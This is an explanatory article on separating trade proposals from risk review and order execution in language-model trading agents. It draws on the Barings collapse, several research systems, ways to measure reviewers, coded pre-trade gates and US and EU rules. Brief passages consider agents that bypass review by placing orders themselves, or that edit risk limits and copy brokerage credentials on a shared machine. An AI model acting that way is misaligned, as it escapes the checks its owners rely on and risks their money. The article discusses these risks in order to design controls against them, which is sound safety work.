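# Separating trade proposals from risk and compliance approval in autonomous trading agents

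## Why trading firms separate proposing a trade from approving it

An autonomous trading agent is a program that chooses trades and can carry them out without a person deciding on each one. Since about 2022, developers have built such agents on language models, the text-trained programs behind products like ChatGPT and Claude. Many of these systems copy the structure of a trading firm. One agent proposes a trade, other agents review it for risk and compliance with market rules, and a separate component sends the order. Trading firms separate these roles because a trader who can also approve and record his own trades can hide mistakes or fraud until the losses are too large for the firm to survive.

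### Orders, positions and limits

An order is an instruction to buy or sell a stated quantity of an asset, such as 100 shares of a company. It can include a price limit, the worst price the trader will accept. Once the order goes through, the trader has a position. A trader who has bought shares is "long" and gains if the price rises, while one who has sold borrowed shares, planning to buy them back later, is "short" and gains if it falls. The profit or loss changes with the market price until the trader closes the position with the opposite trade.

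Traders also use "limit" to mean a cap on what a person or an account may hold or lose. For example, a firm might forbid any account to put more than a tenth of its money into one company. A related tool is the stop-loss, an instruction to sell automatically once the price falls to a set level. A trader who buys 100 shares at $20 with a stop-loss at $18 plans to lose no more than $200. The loss can be larger, because an ordinary stop-loss, once triggered, sells at whatever price the market offers. If bad news arrives overnight and the shares open at $15, the trader loses $500.

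### What each part of the firm does

The trading desk, or front office, decides what to buy and sell. Its traders usually share in their profits through bonuses but do not pay back their losses, so they have a reason to take more risk than the firm would like.

The risk function adds up what the firm could lose across all its positions, sets limits and can refuse a trade that would break them. The compliance function checks whether the law, the market's rules and the firm's own restrictions permit the trade. The two can disagree, as in a legal commentary on Mondaq that describes a hypothetical AI agent deciding to sell £100,000 of shares in its owner's employer. The sale makes economic sense because too much of the owner's wealth is in one company, and a risk manager would probably welcome it. But the owner has inside information about the employer, so the sale may be illegal.

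The back office mainly settles trades after they are made. Its staff make sure that money and securities change hands, and they keep the books. They also check the trading desk's work. The basic back-office controls listed in Zawya (2006) include confirming each transaction, reconciling the cash and settlement accounts, and agreeing positions and profits with the front office. Most of these controls compare what the trader reported with a record from another source.

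Separation of duties is the rule that no one person can both start and approve a transaction. Firms usually also bar the person who made a trade from recording its result. The Association of Corporate Treasurers counts separation of duties among the fundamental controls of any treasury. It gives a second person a chance to catch an honest mistake, and it means that a dishonest trader needs an accomplice. A risk or compliance officer who must approve a trade in advance can reject it before the order reaches the market, whereas checks at settlement can only find a problem after the trade has happened.

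### Barings, 1995

Barings, a London merchant bank more than 230 years old, is the usual example of what happens without this separation. It collapsed in February 1995. The Board of Banking Supervision published the official inquiry's findings that July in its *Report into the collapse of Barings Bank* (1995), and Kenneth Clarke, then Chancellor of the Exchequer, presented them to Parliament the same day (Hansard, 1995).

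Nick Leeson joined Barings' Singapore subsidiary in 1992 as general manager and head trader. The bank allowed him to trade futures (contracts to buy or sell at a fixed price on a later date), but only to profit from small price gaps between the Singapore and Osaka exchanges. Buying on one exchange and selling on the other should have left Barings with almost no exposure to the market's direction. Instead, Leeson bet on the direction of Japanese share and government bond prices. He also sold options, which exposed the bank to unlimited loss, and hid the losses in account 88888.

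The hidden loss was more than £20 million by the end of 1993, more than £200 million a year later, and £827 million at the collapse. Closing the remaining positions brought the total to £927 million, according to the summary of the inquiry in the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995).

Leeson could hide all this because he also ran the back office, which processed the paperwork for his own trades. He was the boss of the other people who worked there, and he recalls in The Independent's *How account 88888 sank Britain's oldest bank* that they "would carry out any of my requests". Having more than one person handle each trade didn't stop him, because the people checking his trades answered to him.

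Managers in London could have stopped him as well, since most of the money came from there. Clarke told Parliament that Barings advanced it without independently checking the requests or trying to match them to any known trading position. The managers seem to have believed they were lending to clients. They did not ask why those loans exceeded £300 million when the clients had put up only about £31 million in collateral, or how a supposedly riskless business could be so profitable. Clarke said that if they had examined the information sent from Singapore to support the requests, they should have found it meaningless.

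In August 1994, Barings' internal auditors reviewed the Singapore office and recommended that Leeson give up the back office, but the bank did not act on the advice. At the end of that year, the hidden losses were still smaller than the group's recorded capital of about £350 million, and the Reserve Bank of Australia thought the bank might have survived if someone had found them then. A quarter of the eventual gross losses came on a single day, and even a good detection system may catch losses that fast too late.

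Barings was one bank where many controls failed together, so its collapse does not prove that separating the two jobs would have been enough. The inquiry's five lessons for management included separation of duties and independent risk management. The managers in London were separate from Leeson and could refuse him money, but they relied on information he supplied and did not test it. An outside audit firm had judged the Singapore controls satisfactory. A firm therefore needs a separate reviewer who is also outside the trader's authority, has information from another source, and examines it.

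### How one language model becomes several agents

A language model by itself takes in text and returns text. A developer turns it into an agent by calling it from a program that runs in a loop. The program gives the model a description of the situation and a list of tools, which are functions that fetch a price, search the news or place an order. When the model returns text that names a tool, the program runs that tool, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. The loop ends when the model returns a final answer.

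*Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 185 studies, describes a trading agent as four connected parts. Perception brings in prices, news and charts. Memory stores earlier observations and results so the code can feed them back later. Reasoning produces a candidate trade, and execution turns it into an order.

A developer can run several agents on the same underlying model (a trained language model) by giving it different text for each one. One call to the model might include instructions to find and justify a promising trade, along with tools for reading the news. Another might include the finished proposal, the account's limits and instructions to look for reasons to refuse it. Each agent can also have its own memory. The model itself does not change between calls, so the agents differ only in the text it receives and the tools the code will run for it.

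Investment firms already divide research this way. Man Group, a large London investment manager, describes its AlphaGPT system as a three-person research team. One agent generates ideas, a second writes the code to test them, and a third, the "Evaluator", applies statistical tests and risk checks, according to Republic World's *Agentic AI Now Runs Research*. AlphaGPT produces research but does not trade.

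Restricting tool access enforces the split between proposing and sending a trade. If the code gives the brokerage account's credentials only to the execution component, the proposing agent cannot send an order, whatever it writes. If both agents can reach the credentials, only the instructions in their prompts maintain the split.

### How far autonomous trading has come by late 2026

The clearest public evidence of agents trading with real money comes from individual investors. On 27 May 2026 the US retail broker Robinhood (2026) announced in *Robinhood is Now Open to Agents* that customers could connect AI agents of their choice to its trading platform. The agent trades in a dedicated account and can spend only the money the customer puts there. At launch it could trade only shares. Robinhood warns in its disclosures that an agent may place orders without the customer's input on each one,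 and that the company does not "control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit" these agents.

The number of agentic accounts at Robinhood has grown quickly from a small base. The Information, citing the company, reported more than 70,000 as of early July. By 29 September, more than 150,000 customers had opened one, according to Robinhood (2026), *Robinhood Puts the Power of Hedge Funds in Every Trader's Pocket*. That was about one in 190 of the company's funded customers, who numbered 28.7 million at the end of the month according to Sci-Tech Today's *Robinhood Q3 2026 Earnings* (2026). These figures don't show how many of the customers with agentic accounts trade regularly, or with how much money. The company also reports almost 30 million tool uses a day, or roughly 200 per account, but a tool use can be as small as looking up a price.

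In the same statement, Robinhood announced agents that customers can build inside its app. A planned feature called Loops will let an agent repeat a strategy around the clock. By default, the customer must approve each trade, but can switch this requirement off at any time. Without it, one agent both chooses the trade and sends it, and the only remaining safeguards are the cap on the money in the account and any checks the law requires the broker to run on orders.

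Professional investors have been more careful. Bloomberg's *AI bots auditioning for Wall Street trading are mostly losing money* describes firms such as JPMorgan and the hedge fund Balyasny using language models nearly everywhere except in trading real money, where they keep a "human in the loop". In November 2026 institutional traders were still calling agentic traders "a long way off", citing the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships (St. Clair, 2026, *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*). Traders have an obvious interest in that conclusion, but *An agentic bank?* (Alexander and Xiao, 2026) also advises skepticism about banks' claims of AI adoption, because the industry has no clear definition of adoption and no agreed way to measure the return.

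Trading results so far give the institutions some support. Bloomberg's main example is Alpha Arena, a series of four two-week contests. In each, the startup Nof1 gave eight leading models $10,000 apiece to trade US technology shares. Together the models lost about a third of the money, and only six of the 32 results were profitable. Given the same prompt, one model made 158 trades and another made 1,418. The contests were short and involved little money, and Bloomberg notes that nobody knows whether stronger models will do better. Academic results also need caution, because only 47 of the 80 systems that Xia and colleagues treated as their core evidence came with explicit transaction costs, and a strategy that trades often can look profitable before those costs are subtracted.

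Some of the separation that Barings lacked is easy to build into trading agents. Code can keep the proposing agent away from the order system more strictly than an office rule ever kept a trader out of the back office, and enforcing a limit in code does not depend on someone who reports to the head trader. Independent judgment and accountability are harder to reproduce. A human risk manager has her own training and her own figures, and she can lose her job for approving a bad trade. Two agents built on the same model have the same training and often read the same data, so they may well make mistakes on the same trades. Even separate AI products may still share memory, credentials or data stores, according to the commentary on Mondaq.

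## How agent systems divide proposal, risk review and execution

When one agent chooses a trade and another reviews it, the first usually sends a trade proposal, a structured record of the asset, the direction (buy or sell), the size, the price limits and the reasons. The problems the reviewer can find depend partly on whether it reads only this record or also looks up the rest of the account and the original news.

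### The example trade

A hypothetical trade makes the systems easier to compare. An account has $10 million of equity (assets minus liabilities). It already holds $900,000 of one company's shares, and the proposing agent recommends buying more.

| Item | Value |
|---|---|
| Account equity | $10,000,000 |
| Existing holding | $900,000 (22,500 shares at $40) |
| Proposed order | Buy 30,000 more shares at $40 ($1,200,000) |
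| Stop-loss on the new shares | $38 |
| Reason given | A news report that another firm is about to bid for the company |
| Largest order the account allows | $1,500,000 |
| Largest holding in one issuer (the company behind the shares) | 20% of equity ($2,000,000) |

If the stop-loss sells at $38 as planned, the new shares lose $60,000, or 0.6% of equity. With the same fall in price, the shares already in the account would lose another $45,000. The order would also raise the whole holding to 21% of equity, just over the issuer limit. A reviewer that reads only the proposal can't find out either fact unless the proposing agent mentions the existing shares.

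Reviewers also differ in what they can do about a problem. An advisory reviewer writes a comment, which the recipient may ignore. Another kind of reviewer can resize the order, for instance cutting it to 27,500 shares so that the holding ends exactly at the limit. A reviewer with a veto can stop the order. Developers call all of these "risk managers", so the name is a poor guide to how much protection the account has.

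### Reviewers that advise

*TradingAgents* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2024) closely copies the structure of a trading firm. Four kinds of analyst agent work at the same time on company accounts, news, social media sentiment and price patterns, and each writes a short report. Two researcher agents then debate the reports, one arguing for buying and one against, while a facilitator agent sets the number of rounds and records which side prevailed. The trader agent reads this material, decides the timing and size of a trade, and writes a report justifying the decision.

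The risk team's agents read the trader's decision and report, discuss the trade from risk-seeking, neutral and cautious points of view, and suggest adjustments. A fund manager agent reads the discussion, decides which adjustments to make and changes the trader's decision. So the risk team only advises, and only the fund manager can resize or refuse the trade. The risk team is also supposed to keep trades within the regulations. TradingAgents has no separate compliance reviewer, and neither do FinCon and AgenticAITA, the two systems described below.

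Xiao and colleagues had the agents exchange written reports because long conversations between agents tend to lose or distort details. In the workflow they describe, however, the risk team starts from the summary written by the trader it is checking. In the example trade, the team would first read the takeover story in that summary, and if the trader left out the sceptical researcher's best objection, the team might never consider it. A risk agent could still look up the earlier reports, because the agents share a record of the system's state.

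It is also unclear who sends the order. The paper lists placing orders in the market among the trader's duties, but its diagram gives execution to the fund manager. This made no difference in the paper's experiments, which were backtests, simulations of how a strategy would have done on past prices. It would matter a great deal with a live brokerage account, because a trader agent that can place orders can bypass review. *The New Quant* (Fu, 2025), a survey of language models in trading, recommends separating research from order routing and logging every prompt and tool call. Xia and colleagues found that only 47 of the 80 systems in their core evidence reported their execution semantics, the rules for turning a decision into a completed trade.

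TradingAgents uses fast models such as OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini to fetch and summarise data, and slower reasoning models such as o1-preview for the analysts, researchers and trader. Xiao and colleagues don't name a model for the risk team or the fund manager. Users can assign a different model to any agent, so the design allows an independent reviewer but doesn't require one.

The backtest covered January to March 2024 and produced returns of 23% to 27% on Apple, Google and Amazon shares. Xiao and colleagues credit debate among the risk agents with keeping the maximum drawdown, the largest fall from a peak to a later low, to around 2% or less. The evidence for that is weak, because they compared the whole system with five simple strategies, such as buying and holding, and did not report a run without the risk team. Some of the simple strategies had smaller drawdowns on Google and Amazon. Xiao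 and colleagues describe the ratio of return to volatility as higher than expected, and attribute this to the system having few pullbacks, or temporary losses, in that period. Three months of results on three large companies are also too small a sample for judging a risk team.

Yu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *FinCon*, gave the reviewer less power still. Analyst agents each process one kind of source, such as news, company reports or recordings of calls with investors, and pass their findings to a manager agent. The manager is the sole decision-maker. *Integrating Large Language Models in Financial Investments and Market Analysis* (2025), a survey, describes it as also executing the trades. When FinCon manages several stocks, the manager chooses only whether to buy, sell or hold each one, and an ordinary optimisation program calculates the sizes. The program picks the weights w that maximise

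expected return (w · μ) − variance (w · Σw),

where μ holds the estimated return of each stock and Σ measures how much the stocks vary and move together. A "buy" restricts a stock's weight to between 0 and 1, and a "sell" to between −1 and 0. This discourages concentration when the estimates show it to be risky, but the formula has no fixed cap like the 20% issuer limit in the example.

FinCon's risk component monitors the account's conditional value at risk (CVaR), which Yu and colleagues define as the average profit or loss on the worst 1% of trading days. Suppose an account has 500 days of results, and on the worst five it lost $200,000, $220,000, $250,000, $310,000 and $420,000. Its CVaR is the average of those five results, −$280,000. If the account then loses $500,000 in one day, that loss replaces the $200,000 loss in the worst five, and CVaR drops to −$340,000. A sudden drop like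 this triggers an alert, and the manager agent takes a cautious stance for that day's trades.

The risk component therefore reviews the account's recent losses and never approves or refuses a particular proposal. In the example, a proposal could exceed the account's issuer limit without changing CVaR, because no money has been lost yet. CVaR also needs a record of at least 100 days, because the worst 1% of a shorter record is less than one day.

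A second part of the component works only during training, when the system trades repeatedly through past market data. After each pass, it compares the results with those of the previous pass and rewrites the text that tells the manager which kinds of information to trust, which is closer to coaching the manager than to approving its trades. Yu and colleagues tested the system with and without both parts and report that each improved performance. This is better evidence than Xiao and colleagues offer for their risk team, but it concerns returns and doesn't show how many good or bad trades the alerts prevented.

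The roles in FinCon differ only in their prompts, except that the audio analyst also uses Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model, to process recordings. Training changes only the prompts, not the language models.

### A reviewer that can refuse

*AGENTICAITA* (Letteri, 2026) describes a system with an analyst agent, a risk manager agent that has a veto, and an executor agent. Letteri split the roles because, he argues, a single model asked to analyse the market, judge the risk and decide on the trade tends to look for confirmation of its first idea. All three agents run on the same model, Alibaba's qwen3.5:9b, which has about 9 billion parameters and is small by 2026 standards.

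The system trades perpetual futures, which are contracts that follow the price of a cryptocurrency and have no expiry date. Every minute, a program checks each market and starts a run if it finds a price move that is either at least 0.3% or at least two standard deviations above the average size of recent moves. The analyst receives recent prices, the buy and sell orders waiting on the exchange, and notes on its past trades in the same asset. It either chooses to wait or writes a proposal with an entry price, a stop-loss, a target price, a size, its reasons and a confidence score between 0 and 1.

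The proposal first has to pass four gates written in ordinary code:

- The proposal must be to buy or to sell short.
- The analyst's confidence must be at least 0.60.
- The stop-loss must be within 2% of the entry price.
- The size must be at most $500.

If a proposal fails any gate, the program rejects it without calling the language model, whatever reasons the analyst gives. The size and stop-loss gates limit the planned loss on a trade to $10. The confidence gate is weaker because it tests a number that the analyst makes up, so an overconfident analyst always passes. All four gates check only one proposal at a time. They would reject the example trade, whose stop is 5% below the purchase price, but would not detect the concentration in one company.

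A proposal that passes goes to the language model for a second review. The model's prompt sets the goal of balancing the portfolio and includes the instruction "Calculate size_usd based on the Analyst's confidence". The model returns an approval or a refusal, a final size and a short summary. The executor, the only agent that can reach the exchange, has to accept that answer. This separates duties clearly on paper, but the $500 check comes before the model sets the final size, and Letteri describes no second check afterwards. Because the model can increase an order, the final size needs a limit too.

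Letteri ran the system for five days in April 2026 on live market data, without sending any orders. It made 157 runs. The analyst chose to wait in 13 of them, so 144 proposals reached the risk manager, which approved 139 and rejected 5.

From these numbers Letteri calculates what he calls agentic friction, the share of runs that ended without a trade:

(13 abstentions + 5 rejections) ÷ 157 = 11.5%.

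Letteri reads this as confirmation of "genuine inter-agent negotiation" and as a sign that several agents produce different outcomes from one. The counts don't support that reading very well. The 13 abstentions happened before any other agent saw a proposal, and a single agent with the option to wait could have produced them too. Letteri attributes all 5 rejections to the coded gates, and the other 139 of the 144 proposals were approved, so the language model approved every proposal it reviewed. Later in the paper, Letteri acknowledges that abstentions and gate rejections differ and says that future work will report them separately.

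The language model could still have influenced trades by changing their size. In one case Letteri describes, the analyst's confidence was 0.70 and the model approved $350, exactly 0.70 times the $500 maximum. If the model did this every time, it was only multiplying the maximum by the analyst's own confidence score. But the average trade was only $188, and the same calculation at the average confidence of about 0.755 would give $378. Either the analyst usually proposed smaller trades or the model cut them. Letteri doesn't report how many proposals the model resized, so its effect could have been large or zero.

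Of the 144 proposals, 142 were to buy, in a week when bitcoin fell by about 15% on Letteri's figures. He calls this tilt the system's main limitation and attributes it to optimism in how language models reason about markets. He proposes adding a "Skeptic Agent" to argue against each trade. The buy proposals should not all be counted as mistakes, since the trades were brief and 72 of the 139 that went ahead made money. But the risk manager had the goal of balancing the portfolio, so it should have flagged that nearly all the proposals were bets in the same direction. Both agents ran on one model, so they may have shared the optimism.

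The trades lost $15.07 in total, before trading costs. Letteri argues that the risk rules still provided a buffer, because the average trade's target gain was three times the amount at risk, so winning a quarter of the time should have been enough to break even. But the average win was $1.11 and the average loss was $1.41. At those amounts, the system needed to win about 56% of the time to break even, and it won 52%. Letteri says that 139 trades over five days are too few to judge performance. They do show that a reviewer can approve a sensible plan that the actual results don't match.

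### Whether proposers respond to review

A veto or cut could also limit risk in later trades if the agent then proposes smaller positions. Xue (2026), in *Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents*, tested whether this happens. Using past data, each model made 52 weekly decisions about what fraction of an account to put in each of the S&P 500 share index, bitcoin and ether. A coded risk layer could reduce or block these positions before a simulator executed them. The next prompt included the number of the model's decisions that the risk layer had cut or blocked, along with details of rejected orders and trading costs.

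In a separate test with 51 US stocks, GPT-5.5 several times proposed putting 160% of the account into Alphabet's two classes of shares, whose prices move almost identically. The risk layer cut this to less than 10%. The model had justified each class separately, citing its recent price rise.

The main measure in the 52-week test was intended exposure, the sum of the sizes of all the positions a model asked for, divided by the account's equity. An exposure of 1.4 means positions worth 140% of the account. The table gives the average exposure before the risk layer intervened and at the next decision. The last two columns come from the late part of each run and compare models that received true reports with models from which Xue withheld them.

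| Model | Interventions | Exposure before | Exposure at next decision | Late exposure, true reports | Late exposure, no reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 38 | 1.42 | 1.14 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 28 | 1.28 | 0.80 | 0.61 | 1.01 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 41 | 1.40 | 1.23 | 1.07 | 1.02 |
| GLM-5 | 38 | 1.47 | 1.19 | 1.00 | 1.10 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 41 | 1.46 | 1.28 | 0.99 | 1.17 |

All five models proposed less exposure on average after an intervention, but not reliably. Gemini reduced its exposure after 75% of interventions and Kimi after 49%. The risk layer intervened again at the next decision 61% to 85% of the time, depending on the model.

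The before-and-after drop probably overstates the effect of the feedback. The risk layer intervenes when a model requests unusually large positions, and a smaller request tends to follow an unusually large one even without feedback. The runs without reports are a better comparison, and intended exposure also fell over time in all of them, by between 0.29 and 0.57. Perhaps the models were responding to the market. They also still had access to the account's actual positions, and may have adjusted their requests because these positions were smaller than requested.

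Late exposure was lower with true reports than with no reports for four of the five models, and slightly higher for Kimi. The difference was large only for Gemini. Xue also gave the models placebo reports with the same format but invented figures, and Gemini's late exposure with these was 0.89. So most of the effect on Gemini seems to have come from the reports' accurate content, and a smaller part from receiving any risk report.

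Each model was run only once with each type of report, so the smaller differences are hard to trust. A second run of Gemini with true reports, which Xue used as the baseline for a different test, lost 20% of the account, compared with 31% in the first. Xue concludes that risk feedback consistently brings models' intentions closer to what the risk layer allows, while its effect on returns varies. The first claim seems too strong, given how much exposure fell without any feedback. It would be safer to say that feedback helps some models by an uncertain amount.

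In a separate test, Xue falsely told three models that the risk layer had repeatedly cut and blocked their trades and had found serious violations. All three reduced their late exposure, GPT-5.5 by 0.04, Claude by 0.10 and Gemini by 0.14. GPT-5.5 and Claude returned about 9 percentage points less than with true reports, while Gemini returned slightly more. A proposing agent that backs down after criticism may not have checked whether the criticism is right, so developers can infer very little about the quality of the review from the agent's response.

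### How to tell whether a reviewer is any good

Developers often report a rejection rate, because the system's log supplies it for free. It can't show whether a reviewer works. Two other measures can. The catch rate is the share of flawed proposals that the reviewer rejects or corrects, and the rest is its miss rate. A false rejection is the refusal of a proposal that was sound, and the false rejection rate is the share of sound proposals that meet this fate. If a fraction p of all proposals is flawed, and the reviewer deals with flaws only by rejecting, then

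rejection rate = p × catch rate + (1 − p) × false rejection rate.

The log gives only the left side. Many combinations on the right produce the same number, as a reviewer that rejects 5 of 144 proposals shows:

| Flawed proposals among the 144 | Flawed ones rejected | Sound ones rejected | Catch rate | False rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 50 | 5 | 0 | 10% | 0% |
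| 50 | 0 | 5 | 0% | 5% |

The first reviewer is perfect and the third is worse than having no reviewer, yet their rejection rates are identical. In AgenticAITA, the five rejected proposals had each broken a coded limit, so the gates applied their own rules correctly, but this doesn't show how many of the other 139 had a flaw that no gate tests for. A falling rejection rate is also ambiguous. In Xue's runs with true reports, the risk layer intervened in every decision in the first quarter of the year and in 69% to 77% of decisions in the last. The models may have made better proposals, or only learned to stay inside the limits.

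To measure a catch rate, a tester has to know which proposals are flawed. Profit doesn't show this, because prices also move for reasons unrelated to the proposal. In the example, the share price might rise even if the takeover report were false. The tester needs to judge each proposal by what was knowable at the time, such as whether it breaks a limit, gets its arithmetic wrong or misstates its source. The simplest method is to start with sound proposals, plant known errors in some, and record how the reviewer handles all of them.

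A reviewer that catches 5 out of 5 planted errors could still have a true catch rate as low as 55%, because at that rate it would catch all five about one time in twenty. It would have to catch 59 out of 59 to raise that lower bound to 95%. It also makes more sense to report a separate catch rate for each kind of error. If a reviewer catches every oversized order but no false news reports, a single overall rate mostly reflects how many of each the tester included.

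Resizing needs its own rule, under which a cut counts as a catch only if it removes the flaw. If a reviewer cut the example order from 30,000 shares to 29,000, the account would still have 20.6% of its equity in one company, although the log would show an intervention. Cutting a sound order is a partial false rejection, because the account gives up some of the expected gain.

False rejections matter because a reviewer can catch every flawed proposal by refusing them all. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 proposals are flawed and cost $60,000 each if they go through, while the other 950 earn $3,000 each on average. A reviewer that catches 60% of the flawed proposals and refuses 4% of the sound ones saves $1.8 million and gives up $114,000. A stricter reviewer that catches 80% but refuses 40% of the sound ones saves $2.4 million and gives up $1.14 million, so it is worth about $430,000 less. Xue found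 a milder trade-off when running the same rule-based trading program with and without the risk layer in 120 simulated markets. The risk layer reduced the largest drawdown by 1.5 percentage points on average and lowered the return by 4.5 points.

A language-model reviewer that works behind coded gates should also be judged by the share it catches of the flaws those gates let through, which is a harder test than the one for the system as a whole. Counting the oversized orders and distant stop-losses that the gates had already stopped would overstate the model's contribution. For AgenticAITA, that share is unknown. Its reviewer issued no vetoes in 139 reviews, so it could have caught flaws only by resizing trades.

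## Checks written as code

All five rejections in AgenticAITA came from ordinary program code, which calculates a number from the proposed order and compares it with a limit. Such code can't take the reasons for a trade into account, but agents also can't change its result by arguing. A gate checks an order before it reaches the market and can reject it, while a detector inspects orders after they have gone out and raises an alert. A hard limit is a gate's limit that is enforced by code and that no agent can override.

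### Six limits as inequalities

The table shows six common gates for an order to buy q shares at a limit price p, applied to the example purchase of 30,000 shares at $40 for an account that already holds 22,500. The limits on order value and concentration belong to the example account, and the other four are illustrative.

| Check | The order passes if | Example order |
|---|---|---|
| Order value | q × p ≤ largest order value | $1,200,000 ≤ $1,500,000: passes |
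| Price band | m × (1 − b) ≤ p ≤ m × (1 + b), where m is the market price and b the width of the band | With m = $40 and b = 5%, $38 ≤ $40 ≤ $42: passes |
| Concentration | (existing holding + open buy orders + q × p) ÷ equity ≤ issuer limit | ($900,000 + $0 + $1,200,000) ÷ $10,000,000 = 21%, above 20%: fails |
| Daily loss | loss so far today + loss if the price falls to the stop ≤ daily limit | $40,000 + 52,500 × $2 = $145,000 ≤ $200,000: passes |
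| Duplicate orders | orders already sent for this proposal + 1 ≤ 1 | 0 + 1 ≤ 1: passes |
| Message rate | messages sent in the last minute + 1 ≤ limit per minute | 0 + 1 ≤ 20: passes |

The order-value check mainly catches mistakes with units. If an agent confused dollars with shares and asked for 1,200,000 shares at $40 each, the order would be worth $48 million and the code would reject it. A cap on the number of shares is also useful, because the calculated value depends on the price data. If the data gave the price as $0.40 instead of $40, an order for 3 million shares would appear to cost $1.2 million and would pass the value check.

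The price band rejects an order whose limit price is far from the market. It can also wrongly reject orders when prices move quickly. If a real takeover bid lifted the shares by 25%, a 5% band around the old price would block every purchase at the new price until the code updated m. The check cannot test an order with no limit price, so the code should either refuse such orders or add a limit price.

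The concentration check has to count the account's unfilled buy orders. Suppose two agents each propose buying 20,000 shares at $40. Added to the existing holding alone, each order would bring the total to $1.7 million, which is within the limit. Together they would bring it to $2.5 million.

The daily-loss check limits only the planned loss. If the shares opened at $34, well below the stop, the account would lose $315,000 on 52,500 shares. This check also needs an exception for sales that reduce a holding. Otherwise, an account that reached its daily limit could not sell the losing position.

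Duplicate orders are a particular risk with agents, because an agent's program may send an order, receive no reply because the connection failed, and send it again. If each proposal has its own identification number, the code can refuse a second order with the same number. This won't help if the agent has lost its record of a trade and writes a new proposal for it, since the new proposal will have a new number. The code can also check for recent orders with the same asset, direction and size, but it will sometimes refuse a sound order, since traders often split a large purchase into equal parts.

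The message-rate check counts every instruction sent to the exchange, including changes and cancellations. It stops a program stuck in a loop, even when each order is small enough to pass the other checks.

### Running the example

The example order fails only the concentration check. The code can reject it or calculate the largest purchase that would pass:

q ≤ (20% × $10,000,000 − $900,000) ÷ $40 = 27,500 shares.

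The smaller order costs $1.1 million and brings the holding to exactly $2 million. If the stop-loss sells the new shares at $38, the loss is $55,000 instead of $60,000. The code should then run all six checks again, because the new size makes it a different order.

This cut leaves no room for the price to rise. At $41, the account's 50,000 shares would be worth $2.05 million, or 20.4% of its equity, without any further purchases. The code therefore needs a separate rule for breaches caused by price changes, such as one that blocks further purchases but doesn't force a sale.

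One drawback of cutting an order rather than rejecting it is that an agent can request far too much, as GPT-5.5 did with Alphabet in Xue's test, and still receive the maximum. The log should record the original request as well as the final order, because a series of large cuts suggests that something is wrong with the proposing agent.

None of the six checks tests whether the takeover report is true. The order has the same size, price and effect on the account either way. Code still gives some protection against a false report by limiting how much the account can have at stake in one company. In this example, the limit is $2 million, and the concentration check reduced the planned loss on the new shares by only $5,000.

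### Where the checks have to sit

A gate protects the account only if every order has to go through it. Only the execution component should hold the brokerage credentials, so the simplest place for the checks is inside that component. It receives the approved proposal, looks up the account and the market price, runs the checks and sends exactly the order it tested.

Nothing should be able to change an order between the last check and the exchange. AgenticAITA breaks this rule because its code checks the order size before the language model sets the final size. Changes to existing orders need the same checks as new orders. Otherwise, an agent can send an order for 100 shares and then raise it to 100,000.

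The code also has to handle orders that arrive together. When an order passes, the code should count its full value against the limits before checking the next one. If two copies of the program check orders at the same time, they need a shared record of these amounts. Otherwise, each may approve an order when the limits have room for only one.

Many agents can write and run programs, so one that runs on the same machine as the checks may be able to edit the limits or copy the brokerage credentials. The owner can prevent this by running the checks on a separate machine or under a user account that the agents can't use. If the market price or the account record is missing or out of date, the code should reject new purchases until it has current data.

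A broker's checks are harder for an agent to avoid than the owner's because they run on the broker's systems. Even if the agent took over all of the owner's systems, its orders would still have to pass the broker's checks.

### What US and EU rules require

The main US rule on these checks is Rule 15c3-5, often called the Market Access Rule, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2010. It applies to brokers and dealers that can trade directly on an exchange or that give customers access to one (Code of Federal Regulations, 2011). A customer who runs a trading agent usually has no duties under the rule, but the customer's broker does.

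The EU equivalent is the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), which covers investment firms that trade using algorithms. In its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, interprets this to include any firm that uses a program to set the timing, price or quantity of an order, even if a person then approves it. A program that only tells a trader about an opportunity doesn't count, provided the execution isn't algorithmic either.

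| Check or power | US Rule 15c3-5 | EU Regulation 2017/589 |
|---|---|---|
| Order value and size | Reject orders beyond appropriate size limits | Set a maximum value and a maximum volume for every instrument |
| Price | Reject orders beyond appropriate price limits | Block or cancel orders outside a price range set for each instrument |
| Concentration | Set credit or capital limits for each customer and, where appropriate, each sector or security | Control exposure to individual instruments, clients, traders and desks where appropriate |
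| Daily loss | Not named | Not named, but firms must set limits on market and credit risk |
| Duplicate orders | Reject orders that appear to be duplicates | Not named, but a strategy must shut down after a set number of repeated executions |
| Message rate | Not named | Limit the number of messages sent to the market |
| Cancelling all open orders | Not named | Must be possible immediately |

Neither text specifies values for the limits. A broker chooses its limits to protect itself and the market, and those limits may be far looser than the account owner would want. The example account's 20% issuer limit is the owner's rule, so the owner can't assume that the broker will enforce it.

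Both laws are stricter about who controls the checks. Rule 15c3-5 puts them under the broker's "direct and exclusive control". The broker may contract out particular checks on legal compliance, but only to a customer that is a registered broker or dealer and has better access to the person behind the trade. Under SEC staff guidance from 2014, summarised by the National Law Review, this customer must not be trading for its own account, and brokers may use risk software from independent suppliers. An ordinary customer therefore can't take over the checks on its own agent, and the broker remains responsible for any checks it contracts out.

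When a firm in the EU lets clients send orders to an exchange through its systems, the European Commission requires those orders to pass through checks that the firm controls, in addition to any that the client runs. Only the firm may change the limits used in its checks. A separate article requires firms to divide trading from risk control and compliance so that nobody can conceal unauthorised trading. Someone who doesn't report to the trader must also monitor algorithmic trading in real time. At Barings, the back-office staff reported to Leeson, the trader whose work they processed.

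The EU regulation requires a firm to have "kill functionality", the ability to withdraw any or all of its unexecuted orders from every exchange at once. The firm must also be able to tell which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order. In a system with several agents, each order should therefore carry a record of the agent that proposed it, so that the firm can stop one agent without stopping the others. Cancelling doesn't undo trades that have already gone through. If the example order had bought 10,000 of its 27,500 shares, the kill function would cancel the other 17,500 and leave the account with the 10,000.

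Rule 15c3-5 requires brokers to reject bad orders before they reach the market and to give surveillance staff immediate reports of completed trades. It doesn't mention or require a way to cancel everything, though a US broker may well have one.

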